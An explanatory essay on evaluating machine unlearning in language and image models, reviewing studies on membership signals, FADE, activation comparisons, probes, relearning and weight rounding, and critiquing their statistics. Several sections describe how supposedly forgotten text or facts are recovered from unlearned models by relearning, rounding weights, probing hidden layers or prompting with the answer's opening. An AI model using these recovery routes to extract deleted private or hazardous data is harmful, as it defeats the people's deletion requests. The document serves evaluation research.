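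The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. On WMDP, the AUC for detecting unlearned texts reached 99.9 with one unlearning method. It was between 56 and 60 on the Harry Potter books, and between 54 and 58 on the TOFU forget set with 5% of the authors. WMDP has no holdout set, so Cohen and colleagues used its test questions instead. The classifier may partly have learned to tell multiple-choice questions from the technical documents in the forget set, which would inflate the WMDP results. Because detection was weak on the books and the 5% TOFU set, failing to detect a text is not good evidence that the model has forgotten it.

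It is also unclear how much of what REMIND detects is residual memorisation. Cohen and colleagues describe the flat losses as a footprint of memorised examples, and texts that were never in the training data, which form a separate group in their test, have less flat losses. But the flatness could be damage caused by unlearning rather than a remnant of the text. In either case the unlearned model differs from a retrained one, whose losses should not differ between forgotten and never-seen texts. Only residual memorisation would suggest that someone could recover the content.

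### Comparing what both models would write

All of these tests except the planted noise depend on texts or questions that the evaluator chooses. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) show how much that choice can matter. They used gradient ascent on the smallest TOFU forget set and applied TOFU's statistical test, which compares the unlearned and retrained models on paraphrased answers. The logarithm of the p-value, for which 0 is ideal, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. With the original answers instead of the paraphrases, it was −31.05. The model was still reciting answers it was meant to forget word for word, so reading its output would have been more informative here than the test on paraphrases.

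Their alternative, FADE, lets the models supply the texts. The evaluator samples 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model U and another 100 from the retrained model R, and calculates how probable each answer is under both models. For a question c, the score is

FADE = average of log(R(x|c) / U(x|c)) over answers x from R + average of log(U(x|c) / R(x|c)) over answers x from U

Suppose the retrained model answers "doctor" 49% of the time, answers "teacher" 49% of the time and refuses 2% of the time, while the unlearned model refuses 98% of the time and gives each of those answers 1% of the time. The true answer is "florist", which neither model ever gives, so both models' outputs could have low similarity to it. Each of the two averages is about 3.7, and FADE is about 7.5. If the unlearned model gave each response as often as the retrained one, FADE would be 0.

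Cho and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B. They compared retrained models from three training runs with one another to find out how low FADE could realistically go, and no unlearning method came close to that baseline. NPO and a method that trains the model to prefer refusals levelled off far from it. Gradient ascent, with or without retain training, moved the model further from the retrained one as unlearning continued. A method that some of the same researchers had proposed earlier also fell short, even though it did nearly perfectly on TOFU's own test for the largest forget set.

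One question is about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the civil engineer from the earlier TOFU example. One retrained model's most likely answer, with a probability of about 0.30, was that he is a professional videographer. The other two retrained models gave this answer probabilities of about 0.06 and 0.002, so a single guess depends heavily on chance in training. But the refusal-trained model gave it a probability of less than one in a million, and the NPO model about one in 80 billion.

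The refusal-trained model's likely answers included "My understanding doesn't cover that subject" and two sentences saying that the father is a civil engineer. The retrained model assigned both of those sentences extremely low probability, so FADE detected a remnant of the forget set that a single refusal would have hidden. The model trained with gradient ascent only repeated the word "narratives", which also raises FADE but does not show what the model retains.

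FADE has no sign, so it can't distinguish these two cases. It also has no upper limit, so a few long, nonsensical answers can dominate the average. Gradient ascent moved the model away from the retrained model, so it failed to match retraining. The examples suggest that damage was the main reason, and the increased distance does not show that the model remembered more of the forget set than before. To find out what a high score means, the evaluator has to read the answers or use a test specific to the forgotten facts.

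### Who can run these tests?

None of these measurements works from a single generated answer alone, and most require data or models that few people have.

| Test | Access to the unlearned model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact memorisation | Most probable token after any given text | The forgotten text, and a retrained model's score to compare with |
| Privacy leakage | Token probabilities for any given text | Forgotten texts, similar holdout texts and a retrained model |
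| Gradient attack in FUMA | All weights, with the adapter kept separate | Candidate questions or topics |
| Planted noise | All weights | A record of noise added during training |
| REMIND | Loss on any given text | Labelled examples of all three groups |
| FADE | Sampled answers and their probabilities | One or more retrained models, with the same access |

Cohen and colleagues call REMIND a black-box method because it doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need loss values, which a chat window doesn't provide. Programming interfaces that return probabilities often return them only for tokens the model has generated, not for text the user supplies. So a person who has asked a company to delete their data would usually need the company's cooperation to run any of these tests.

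The company has the model's weights, but it may not have a retrained model or a suitable holdout set. Dorna and colleagues did not use privacy measures to choose settings for the unlearning methods they compared, because in practice a developer would lack both. The company can still calculate exact memorisation and look for individual facts to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability. High probability on a name or a date that no one could guess from the context is good evidence of memorisation, even without a retrained model to compare with.

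## Is the forgotten text still in the model's weights?

A developer who has an unlearned model's weights can examine its activations for signs of the forgotten text. They can also change the weights slightly, by further training or rounding, and see whether the text comes back. Researchers have used both approaches to argue that unlearned models keep material they no longer output. Even when a test succeeds, it is difficult to show that the material was already in the model and was not introduced by the test.

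### Two ways to examine activations

Comparing the activations of two separately trained models number by number doesn't work, because the third number in one model may play the role of the fortieth in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two models relate inputs to each other instead. The evaluator runs the same inputs through both models, collects the activations at one layer and subtracts their average. For each model, they then multiply the activations for every input with those for every other input, which gives a table of how similar the model makes each pair. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

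CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

X and Y hold the two models' centred activations, with one row per input, so XXᵀ and YYᵀ are the tables. The numerator is the sum of the products of the tables' matching entries. The ratio lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model gives four inputs the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If a second model rotates these activations by 90 degrees, the cosine between the old and new activations is 0 for every input. But the activations keep the same positions relative to each other, so CKA is 1. If the second model instead leaves the first two activations unchanged and replaces the last two with (0, 0), the last two inputs can no longer be told apart, and CKA falls to 4/(√8 · 2), or about 0.71.

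A probe is a small model, usually a classifier, that an evaluator trains to predict something from another model's activations without changing that model. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a photograph shows an aeroplane, the activations contain usable information about aeroplanes. However, the probe also learns from its labelled training examples, so some of its success may come from them.

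### Equal outputs, different activations

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that two models can give identical outputs and still have different activations. They consider a classifier that multiplies its final activations h by a matrix W to get a score for each class. If there is a nonzero list of numbers z for which Wz = 0, then

W(h + z) = Wh + Wz = Wh

so adding z to the activations has no effect on the scores. Now take a retrained model and add z to its activations for every input in the forget set. The new model gives the same answers as the retrained one to all inputs, but its activations on the forget set are different.

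For example, if W ignores the third of three activations, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) produce the same output. In the proof, every forgotten input gets the same addition, so someone could use it to tell that an input belongs to the forget set, but not to learn anything else about the input. CKA calculated on the forget set alone would miss this addition, because subtracting the average removes it. But a model could also use the ignored activation to store something different for each input. The theorem shows that matching outputs can't guarantee matching activations, and it takes experiments to find out what real unlearning methods leave behind.

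Yong and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on photographs from ten classes and made it forget the 5,000 images of aeroplanes. For comparison, they trained ten reference models without those images, plus an eleventh that they kept out of the reference set as a check. The table gives each model's average CKA with the ten reference models on the forgotten images, and a probe's accuracy at recognising the forgotten class.

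| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy on forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| **Retrained** | **0%** | **0.800** | **45.1%** |

SCRUB trains a model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere. It succeeded completely, judged by the model's answers, which were 0% accurate on aeroplanes and 99% accurate on the other classes. But the model's CKA was 0.517, far below the held-out retrained model's 0.800 and below the ten reference models' range of 0.777 to 0.836. It was also below the original model's 0.580, so by this measure SCRUB moved the activations further from those of a retrained model.

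The probe, however, recognised aeroplanes from SCRUB's activations 46.0% of the time, almost the same as for the retrained model. POUR-P, which removes a direction from the final activations, has a higher CKA than SCRUB but also the highest probe accuracy of any unlearned model. A low CKA therefore shows that a model differs from a retrained one, but not that it remembers more, because general damage or over-unlearning could also lower CKA.

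The choice of layer matters too. At the first three of the four layers that Yong and colleagues examined, even the original model, which had learned to recognise aeroplanes, had a CKA of about 0.9 with a model retrained without them. An evaluator who looked only at those layers would have seen little difference between the two.

These results carry over to language models only in part. The experiments cover image classifiers that forget a whole class, which makes up a tenth of the training data in the main experiment. Deleting one article from a language model is a much smaller change. Two retrained language models might differ from each other more than removing one article would change either of them.

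The proof also fits image classifiers better than language models. ResNet-18 turns 512 final activations into ten scores, which leaves at least 502 dimensions in which the activations can change without affecting the output. Llama-2-7B turns 4,096 activations into scores for 32,000 tokens, so any change in its last-layer activations probably affects at least one score. A language model could still keep information in a direction that has very little effect on the output, or in an earlier layer, in a form that later layers don't use.

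### Reading answers from the hidden layers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), the group behind leak@k, looked for such information in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it*, which shares its main title with Wei and colleagues' study of related facts. They start with a theorem about a direction in the activations along which a sensitive fact S has an effect. Let μ be the size of that effect, τ² the variance of the noise in the same direction, and ε the most that a step of length one in this direction can change the relative scores of the next tokens. Then

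information about S in the activations ≥ ½ · log(1 + N/τ²)

information about S in the next token, given the prompt ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

N is a measure of how widely μ varies, and it equals the variance if μ follows a bell curve. If that variance is 4, the noise variance is 1 and ε is 0.01, the activations hold at least 0.80 units of information about the fact and the next token reveals at most 0.0004. (One yes-or-no answer with even odds is worth 0.69 of these units.)

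These numbers make the theorem look more conclusive than it is. Its first line includes information about S that the prompt already contains, while its second line counts only what the next token adds. It also treats part of the activations as noise independent of the prompt, but a language model normally computes its activations entirely from the text it is given. The theorem is better read as an illustration of how an output layer could hide information than as proof that unlearned models do.

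Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of the model to write the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. Each probe was a new output layer that started as a copy of the model's own. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested them on the other 20%. Most earlier probes only had to choose among a few options rather than write an answer.

On TOFU, probes on the hidden layers of nearly all the unlearned models recovered more correct answers than the models gave. On the MUSE news articles, several models reproduced almost none of the original wording, but probes at several layers recovered a significant amount of it. One question was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe at layer 28 answered 2005.

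It is hard to know how much of this comes from memory, because the study did not train the same probes on a retrained model. The probes are fairly large, with about 131 million adjustable numbers in each new output layer for Llama-2-7B. TOFU's 400 questions cover only 20 authors, so a random split would put other questions about the same authors in the probe's training data. The probe could learn from these what kind of books an author writes or what a typical answer looks like. The year of a party is also fairly easy to guess when the articles are about recent news.

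This effect can be large in image classifiers. A probe recognised aeroplanes 45% of the time from the activations of a model that had never trained on them, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. The probe's accuracy came from its own training and the features that the model had learned from the other nine classes.

### Training the model again

In a relearning test, the evaluator briefly trains the unlearned model further and measures what it recovers. The simplest version trains on the forget set itself. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model. The researchers used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests, then fine-tuned it once on all of that material. The learning rate in the table sets the size of each unlearning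 step.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy: original, unlearned, relearned | Retain-set accuracy: original, unlearned, relearned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9%, 16.8%, 80.8% | 65.5%, 14.4%, 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% |

The rise in forget-set accuracy from 9.1% to 80.0% is weak evidence that anything had remained, because the model had just trained on the forget set. The retain-set results are more convincing. Accuracy on the retain set rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, almost the original level, even though the relearning data did not include it. Brief training on other texts could hardly have taught the model all of this from nothing, so most of the ability must have survived unlearning. It would be surprising if only the knowledge specific to the forget set had disappeared.

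The largest learning rate destroyed the model, and relearning brought back almost nothing. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from what a developer wants, which is for the model to lose the forget set permanently and keep everything else. They came closest with WAGLE, which changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. It lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data then raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%.

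They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified. In their main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They trained the WAGLE model only on unrelated data or part of the retain set, which is an easier test to pass.

Xu and colleagues also used CKA, but they compared each model with the original. After a single unlearning request, CKA stayed close to 1, which they take as evidence that the model kept its internal structure. This shows that unlearning changed little overall, but it is weaker evidence about the forgotten texts, because a model retrained without a few abstracts would probably also have a CKA close to 1 with the original.

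### Leaving the answers out

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) kept the tested answers out of the relearning data. If the model produces an answer again after relearning, it can't simply have copied it from that data.

In a TOFU experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten invented authors. They chose one book by each author and set aside every question-and-answer pair that mentioned it. They drew the relearning data from the remaining pairs and checked that it did not contain enough information to infer the missing titles. One question asks for a book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti other than "Promise by the Seine". The original model answered "Le Petit Sultan", and the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After relearning from pairs that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", the model again answered "Le Petit Sultan".

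The test recovered more than 70% of the missing titles when unlearning had been brief. It recovered fewer after longer unlearning, or when relearning continued past about 40 steps. A relearning test may therefore fail only because the evaluator trained for the wrong length of time.

A similar experiment on Harry Potter removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the relearning data, and the model still recovered the name. This result is less impressive because Llama-2 had surely learned Hermione's name in its original training, where an invented book title would not have appeared.

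Hu and colleagues also tested whether exact wording would return. They fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then applied several unlearning methods. For relearning, they used general facts about the main characters that GPT-4 wrote, with no text from the excerpt. The scores below are the average ROUGE-L overlap when each model continued 15 passages. The original model scored 0.84.

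| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

General facts about Harry and Ron don't determine the next 40 words of a particular passage, so most of the increase from NPO's 0.03 to 0.72 must come from what the model had already learned. An evaluator who had stopped at 0.03 would have wrongly concluded that the wording was gone. Llama-2 may have learned some of the wording in its original training, which could have included parts of the novel. The averages are imprecise because they cover only 15 passages, but an increase of 0.69 is far too large to be due to chance.

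To see why this happens, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". They trained the model to forget the lists until it never produced the pair, then trained it on the same lists cut off after "Anthony". These shortened lists never contained "Mark", but the probability of "Mark" after "Anthony" rose along with the probability of "Anthony".

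The model reproduced the pair more often the more times it had appeared in the original data. After 17 steps of relearning, the model produced the pair in every test if it had appeared seven times, in 97% of tests if it had appeared five times, in 23% if three times, and in none if once. This is good evidence of memory, because the relearning data could not have supplied the second name. The unlearning methods lower the probability of each token but can leave the association between tokens largely in place, so making one token likely again helps to restore the next.

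The relearning text does not have to be very similar to the forgotten text, though similarity helps. The lists ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in 100% of tests, lists of women's names in 20%, and meaningless text in 9%.

### Rounding the weights

Companies often round a model's weights to lower precision so that the model needs less memory. With four bits per weight, for example, each weight can take only 16 values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, from the 2025 ICLR conference, found that this rounding can bring back material that a model seemed to have forgotten.

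Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning because unlearning methods are designed to limit damage to the rest of the model, so they tend to change each weight only slightly. Suppose each weight is rounded to the nearest 0.1, and unlearning lowers one from 0.32 to 0.28. Both values round to 0.3, so rounding erases the change. If the same happens to most of the weights, the rounded unlearned model will be nearly the same as the rounded original.

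Unlike relearning, rounding gives the model no new training data, so if a rounded model recites a passage that the full-precision model did not, the information must already have been in the weights. A correct answer to a single question could be a lucky guess, so it makes sense to round a retrained model as well for comparison.

A text that stays hidden after rounding may still be in the model. Xu and colleagues found that rounding, adversarial prompts and examples in the prompt all failed to restore models that had collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set, even when relearning could. A method can also pass the rounding test just by making larger changes to the weights. SURE, the ICLR paper's remedy, does this by using a high learning rate on selected parts of the model.

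### What later methods changed

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested SURE and two other methods designed to make forgetting harder to reverse. SAM extends NPO by searching for small weight changes that would bring the text back and training the model to withstand them. Their own method, PARS, repeatedly trains probes to recover the forget set from several hidden layers, then changes the model to make the probes fail. To test whether the text would return, they trained each model for 75 steps on a small part of the MUSE news forget set.

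| Method | Wording, before and after relearning | Facts, before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 13.9, 78.9 | 47.1, 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3, 41.5 | 41.3, 50.1 |
| SURE | 0.0, 39.5 | 38.7, 49.5 |
| SAM | 0.0, 41.3 | 42.3, 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9, 26.8 | 40.1, 45.3 |

Before relearning, the last four methods look almost perfect on wording. Afterwards, SURE and SAM are barely better than ordinary NPO. PARS resists relearning better. Its inventors' table shows that it reduces the wording score by 35% and the facts score by 10% relative to SAM, although they wrote that the reductions were 61% and 19%. On TOFU, PARS and NPO have the same score after relearning.

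On TOFU, PARS probably over-unlearned the forget set and left a conspicuous sign of the deletion. In a membership inference test where a higher score means that the text looks more familiar, PARS scored −104.6, while the original model scored −1.8 and the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3.

Relearning tests can overstate how much of a text remained in the model. In the table, SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, had a wording score of 78.9 after relearning, compared with only 56.3 for the original model before unlearning, so the extra training must have taught the model some of the articles' wording. The same may be true of part of the increase for the other methods.

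### When the test supplies the answer

The main objection to the evidence from probes and relearning is that both involve training, which can put information into a model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that some tests reintroduce the information they are supposed to detect, and recommends tests that add as little information as possible. It also finds that results vary by task, so existing tests may make unlearning look more or less effective than it is.

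The problem can arise even when the evaluator doesn't change the model's weights. A soft token is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word's embedding in the prompt. An evaluator can adjust a few soft tokens until the model produces a chosen text. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that this works whether or not the model was trained on the text, and even for random strings. The evaluator uses the chosen text to find the right numbers, so the numbers can encode the text.

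The best remedy is to run the same test on a model retrained without the text, using the same relearning data, number of steps and settings. Suppose relearning raises the unlearned model's score to 0.60 and the retrained model's to 0.45. Only the difference of 0.15 is evidence of residual memorisation, because the retrained model had not been trained on the text before the test.

Yong and colleagues did this with their image classifiers. They trained each classifier on five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes through the data it needed to recognise at least 90% of new images from that class.

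| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrained** | **7 of 10** | **44–48** | **36–58%** |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Most of the retrained models also reached 90%, although they had never seen the class before, so reaching 90% does not by itself show that a model retained anything about the class. But the models treated with SSD, a method that weakens the weights most important to the forget set, needed only 25 to 35 passes, compared with 44 to 48 for the retrained models, and were still accurate on the other classes. This suggests that they retained something about the class. POUR-D, a variant of POUR-P, was even faster in the two runs that succeeded.

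SCRUB was by far the fastest, but its accuracy on the other classes had fallen to zero. It may have learned to call nearly everything an aeroplane, which requires no memory of aeroplanes. Amnesiac, which trains the model on wrong labels, never reached 90%, yet the probe had recognised the class much more often from its activations than from those of the retrained model. A relearning test can therefore give a false alarm for a damaged model and miss remaining knowledge in another, so the evaluator should check performance on the retain set and use more than one kind of test.

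The choice of relearning data matters less with a retrained control, but leaving out the answers still helps. If the data contains every answer, both models may soon score close to 1, and the difference between them disappears even if the unlearned model had retained the text. Without the answers, the retrained model can only guess, so anything the unlearned model has retained is easier to see.

Reisizadeh and colleagues could have run this control on TOFU, where retraining a model of the size they probed takes only minutes. A company without a retrained model could run relearning or probing tests on comparable facts that its model never encountered and use the results as a rough baseline. The comparison becomes less reliable the more the two sets of facts differ.

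## How well does cosine similarity do when the measures themselves are tested?

When two tests of an unlearned model disagree, it is hard to tell which is right, because nobody knows for certain what the model retains. Researchers therefore try the measures on models they have trained themselves, some with a given text and others without it. They score all the models and count how often one trained on the text scores higher than one that wasn't.

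### Counting pairs

Suppose four models trained on a text have cosine scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and four models that never saw it have scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each trained model with each untrained one gives 16 pairs. Three of the trained models score higher than all four of the others, and the fourth scores higher than two, so the trained model has the higher score in 14 pairs. The AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Membership inference uses the same statistic to compare texts instead of models, and 0.5 again means chance.

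The "curve" in the name plots correct flags against false ones as the threshold for flagging a model changes. In the example, flagging every model above 0.55 catches three of the four trained models with no false flags. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the fourth but also flags two models that never saw the text.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rose by 0.1, the AUC would still be 0.875. A measure can therefore have an excellent AUC and still leave an evaluator unsure what score to expect from a model that has forgotten the text.

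### Twelve measures on sixty models

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures in this way, using the largest TOFU forget set and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They trained thirty models that learned the facts about the 20 authors in the forget set and thirty that did not. Of the first thirty, ten learned the facts from the original answers, ten from paraphrased answers and ten from biographies. Of the others, ten trained on the retain set alone, ten on the retain set plus wrong answers to the forget-set questions, and ten on the retain set plus biographies of random celebrities. This variety makes it harder for a measure to do well by detecting only the format of the training data. Within each group of ten, the models differed in learning rate and length of training.

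Dorna and colleagues call a measure's AUC on these sixty models its faithfulness. They also tested robustness, starting from about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. For each measure, they kept only the models that had lost no more than 20% of their usefulness and that the measure classed as unlearned. Then they rounded each model's weights to four bits, or trained it once on the whole forget set, and scored it again.

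The rounding score is the measure's value before rounding divided by its value after, capped at 1. A measure that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.5. The relearning score is the measure's rise in a retrained model divided by its rise in the unlearned one, also capped at 1. A measure that rises by 0.2 in the retrained model and 0.5 in the unlearned one scores 0.4, because the unlearned model, which had passed, regained the material suspiciously fast. The overall score is a harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

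| Measure | Faithfulness (AUC) | Rounding | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability, paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased version | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability, true answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
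| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE, jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength, which did best, is one minus the share of the true answer that the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. In the earlier example of the key under the blue flowerpot, supplying "Under" was enough, so the score is 3/4, the same as for exact memorisation. If the model instead predicts "Under the blue" and misses "flowerpot", exact memorisation is still 3/4 but extraction strength is 0. The 0 seems the better description of a model that no longer reveals the hiding place. *Towards Effective Evaluations and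 Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2025) had already found extraction strength the most robust of four measures.

Membership inference fills the last three places, partly because of its sensitivity to rounding.

The overall ranking also rewards stability, sometimes too much. The probability of a paraphrased answer ties for third place despite having the lowest AUC. As Dorna and colleagues point out, a measure that never changed would be perfectly robust but useless. For someone who only wants to know whether a model has learned a text, the faithfulness column matters most, and ROUGE is second from bottom there. When a model that learned the facts is compared with one that never did, the second has the higher ROUGE score about one time in five. Small gaps in this column mean little, because with thirty models in each group, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06. The error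 is probably larger here, since many of the models are earlier and later versions from the same training run.

None of the twelve measures is a cosine between embeddings, and we can't assume that a cosine score would perform like ROUGE. It would probably do better on the models that learned from biographies, since they may give the right facts in different words. But it might do worse on the ten models that learned wrong answers to the same questions, because a fluent sentence with the wrong name tends to have a high cosine. Dorna and colleagues have released the models, so anyone can calculate how well cosine does.

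Even a high AUC on these sixty models would not show that a measure can detect suppressed knowledge, which is what an evaluator usually needs to do. Nobody had applied an unlearning method to the thirty models that knew the facts, so nothing discouraged them from answering. Detecting knowledge after suppression is harder, and the robustness tests examine this only indirectly. Cohen and colleagues did use unlearned models when they developed REMIND, and ROUGE-L was barely better than chance at picking out the forgotten texts. Dorna and colleagues also caution that their findings need testing on more unlearning set-ups and methods.

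A measure with a good AUC can still lead to a bad choice of method. When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods only on memorisation and usefulness, gradient ascent with retain training came first, and a retrained model would have ranked behind six of the eight. When they added privacy to the ranking, gradient ascent with retain training came last.

### Agreement on what the model reveals

Most of the evidence for cosine similarity comes from *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. In its main experiment, a Llama-2 chat model unlearned ten TOFU authors and was then trained briefly on harmless data. The test questions asked for the authors' full names. One set of relearning data contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, so it resembled the test questions in form but included none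 of the names being tested.

The researchers then measured in three ways how far the names had returned. They searched the model's answer for the exact name, asked GPT-4o whether the answer had fully recovered it, and calculated the cosine similarity between Sentence-BERT embeddings of the model's answers before and after unlearning.

| Relearning data | Steps | Exact name | Cosine score | GPT-4o |
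|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same authors, other questions | 11 | 0.0 | 0.007 | 0.0 |
| | 23 | 0.0 | 0.015 | 0.0 |
| | 35 | 0.0 | 0.016 | 0.0 |
| | 47 | 0.0 | 0.025 | 0.0 |
| Other authors, name questions | 11 | 0.2 | 0.249 | 0.3 |
| | 23 | 0.8 | 0.711 | 0.9 |
| | 35 | 0.7 | 0.707 | 1.0 |
| | 47 | 0.7 | 0.725 | 0.9 |

The correlations of 0.995 and 0.997 mentioned earlier come from this comparison. They suggest that an encoder that needs little compute can replace a language-model judge for tracking whether forgotten answers come back.

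The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Calculating them from the eight rows above gives the same two figures, so they appear to be based on only eight averages. In four of those rows the model had recovered nothing, and in three it had recovered most of the names. Any measure that rises when names reappear would correlate strongly across such a wide gap. The measures no longer agree across the last three rows, where the exact-name rate peaks at 23 steps, GPT-4o's verdict at 35 and the cosine at 47. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but the data don't show that a cosine score can distinguish a model that leaks 70% of the names from one that leaks 90%, or identify the individual answers that leak.

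A larger problem is that all three measures use the same generated answer. If that answer omits the name, all three will be low, whatever the model has stored. After 47 steps on other questions about the same authors, all three were at or close to zero. Yet training on the names of different authors brought back most of the missing names, and a name like "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" can't be guessed from a list of other people's names.

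In another experiment, which needed no further training, the researchers gave the unlearned model the question and the opening of the original answer, up to where the name should appear. The model supplied the correct name about 90% of the time. Its answers about different authors had used nearly the same sentence, and unlearning had suppressed that shared sentence more than the names. When the researchers rephrased the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, the same prompt recovered 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later.

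### When a similar text stays in the training data

A measure also has to work when the retain set contains texts much like the forgotten ones. *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 400 abstracts of scientific papers from each of 20 subject areas, all published after the release of Llama-2. Each area represents a different data owner, and one owner's abstracts form the forget set. The paper also ran similar tests on TOFU.

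They retrained Llama-2-7B without the forget set and calculated how often a text from the retain set scored higher than one from the forget set. This is another AUC, but it compares texts within a single model. They then repeated the test after adding paraphrases or exact copies of the forget set to the retain set, as if another owner had supplied them.

| Data and measure | Nothing added | Paraphrases added | Exact copies added |
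|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, ROUGE-L | 0.908 | 0.798 | 0.510 |
| TOFU, truth ratio | 0.747 | 0.472 | 0.508 |
| TOFU, watermark | 0.928 | 0.954 | 0.926 |
| Abstracts, ROUGE-L | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.334 |
| Abstracts, factual questions | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.492 |
| Abstracts, watermark | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.957 |

With exact copies, ROUGE-L is no better than chance on TOFU and worse than chance on the abstracts. This isn't a flaw in ROUGE-L, because the retrained model was trained on the same words in the other owner's copy and can legitimately repeat them, and nobody can tell from the words alone whose copy they came from.

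Embedding cosine similarity is not one of the measures in the table, but it would probably do worse than ROUGE-L on the abstracts. ROUGE-L still worked well there because the paraphrases shared relatively little wording with the originals, with an average recall of about 0.65. But their similarity in meaning was 0.94, which suggests that a model that recited the permitted paraphrase would get almost as high a cosine score as one that recited the forgotten abstract.

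Lu and colleagues instead propose a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording of a text. Before training, each owner uses a secret key to reword their texts with this pattern while keeping the meaning. The model learns the pattern in training, and the owner can later use the key to look for it in the model's answers. Two owners' copies of the same text carry different patterns, so the AUC stays above 0.92 even with exact copies. Checking one answer takes about 0.015 seconds and requires only the generated text.

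They also wanted the average score to be proportional to the share of the forget set that still influences the model. To test this, they trained models on the retain set plus varying fractions of the forget set, then measured how well a straight line through zero fitted the scores, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. On the abstracts, R² was at least 0.96 for the watermark. For ROUGE-L, it was 0.65 with nothing added to the retain set and −37 with exact copies added.

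This test heavily penalizes any measure that doesn't start at zero. Suppose a score rises in a straight line from 0.6, with none of the forget set in training, to 1.0, with all of it. With five evenly spaced points, the best line through zero has an R² of −5, even though the score perfectly tracks the share of the forget set used in training. An evaluator with a retrained model could fix this by subtracting the 0.6. Without a retrained model, a cosine score would have the same problem, because its floor is usually above zero too.

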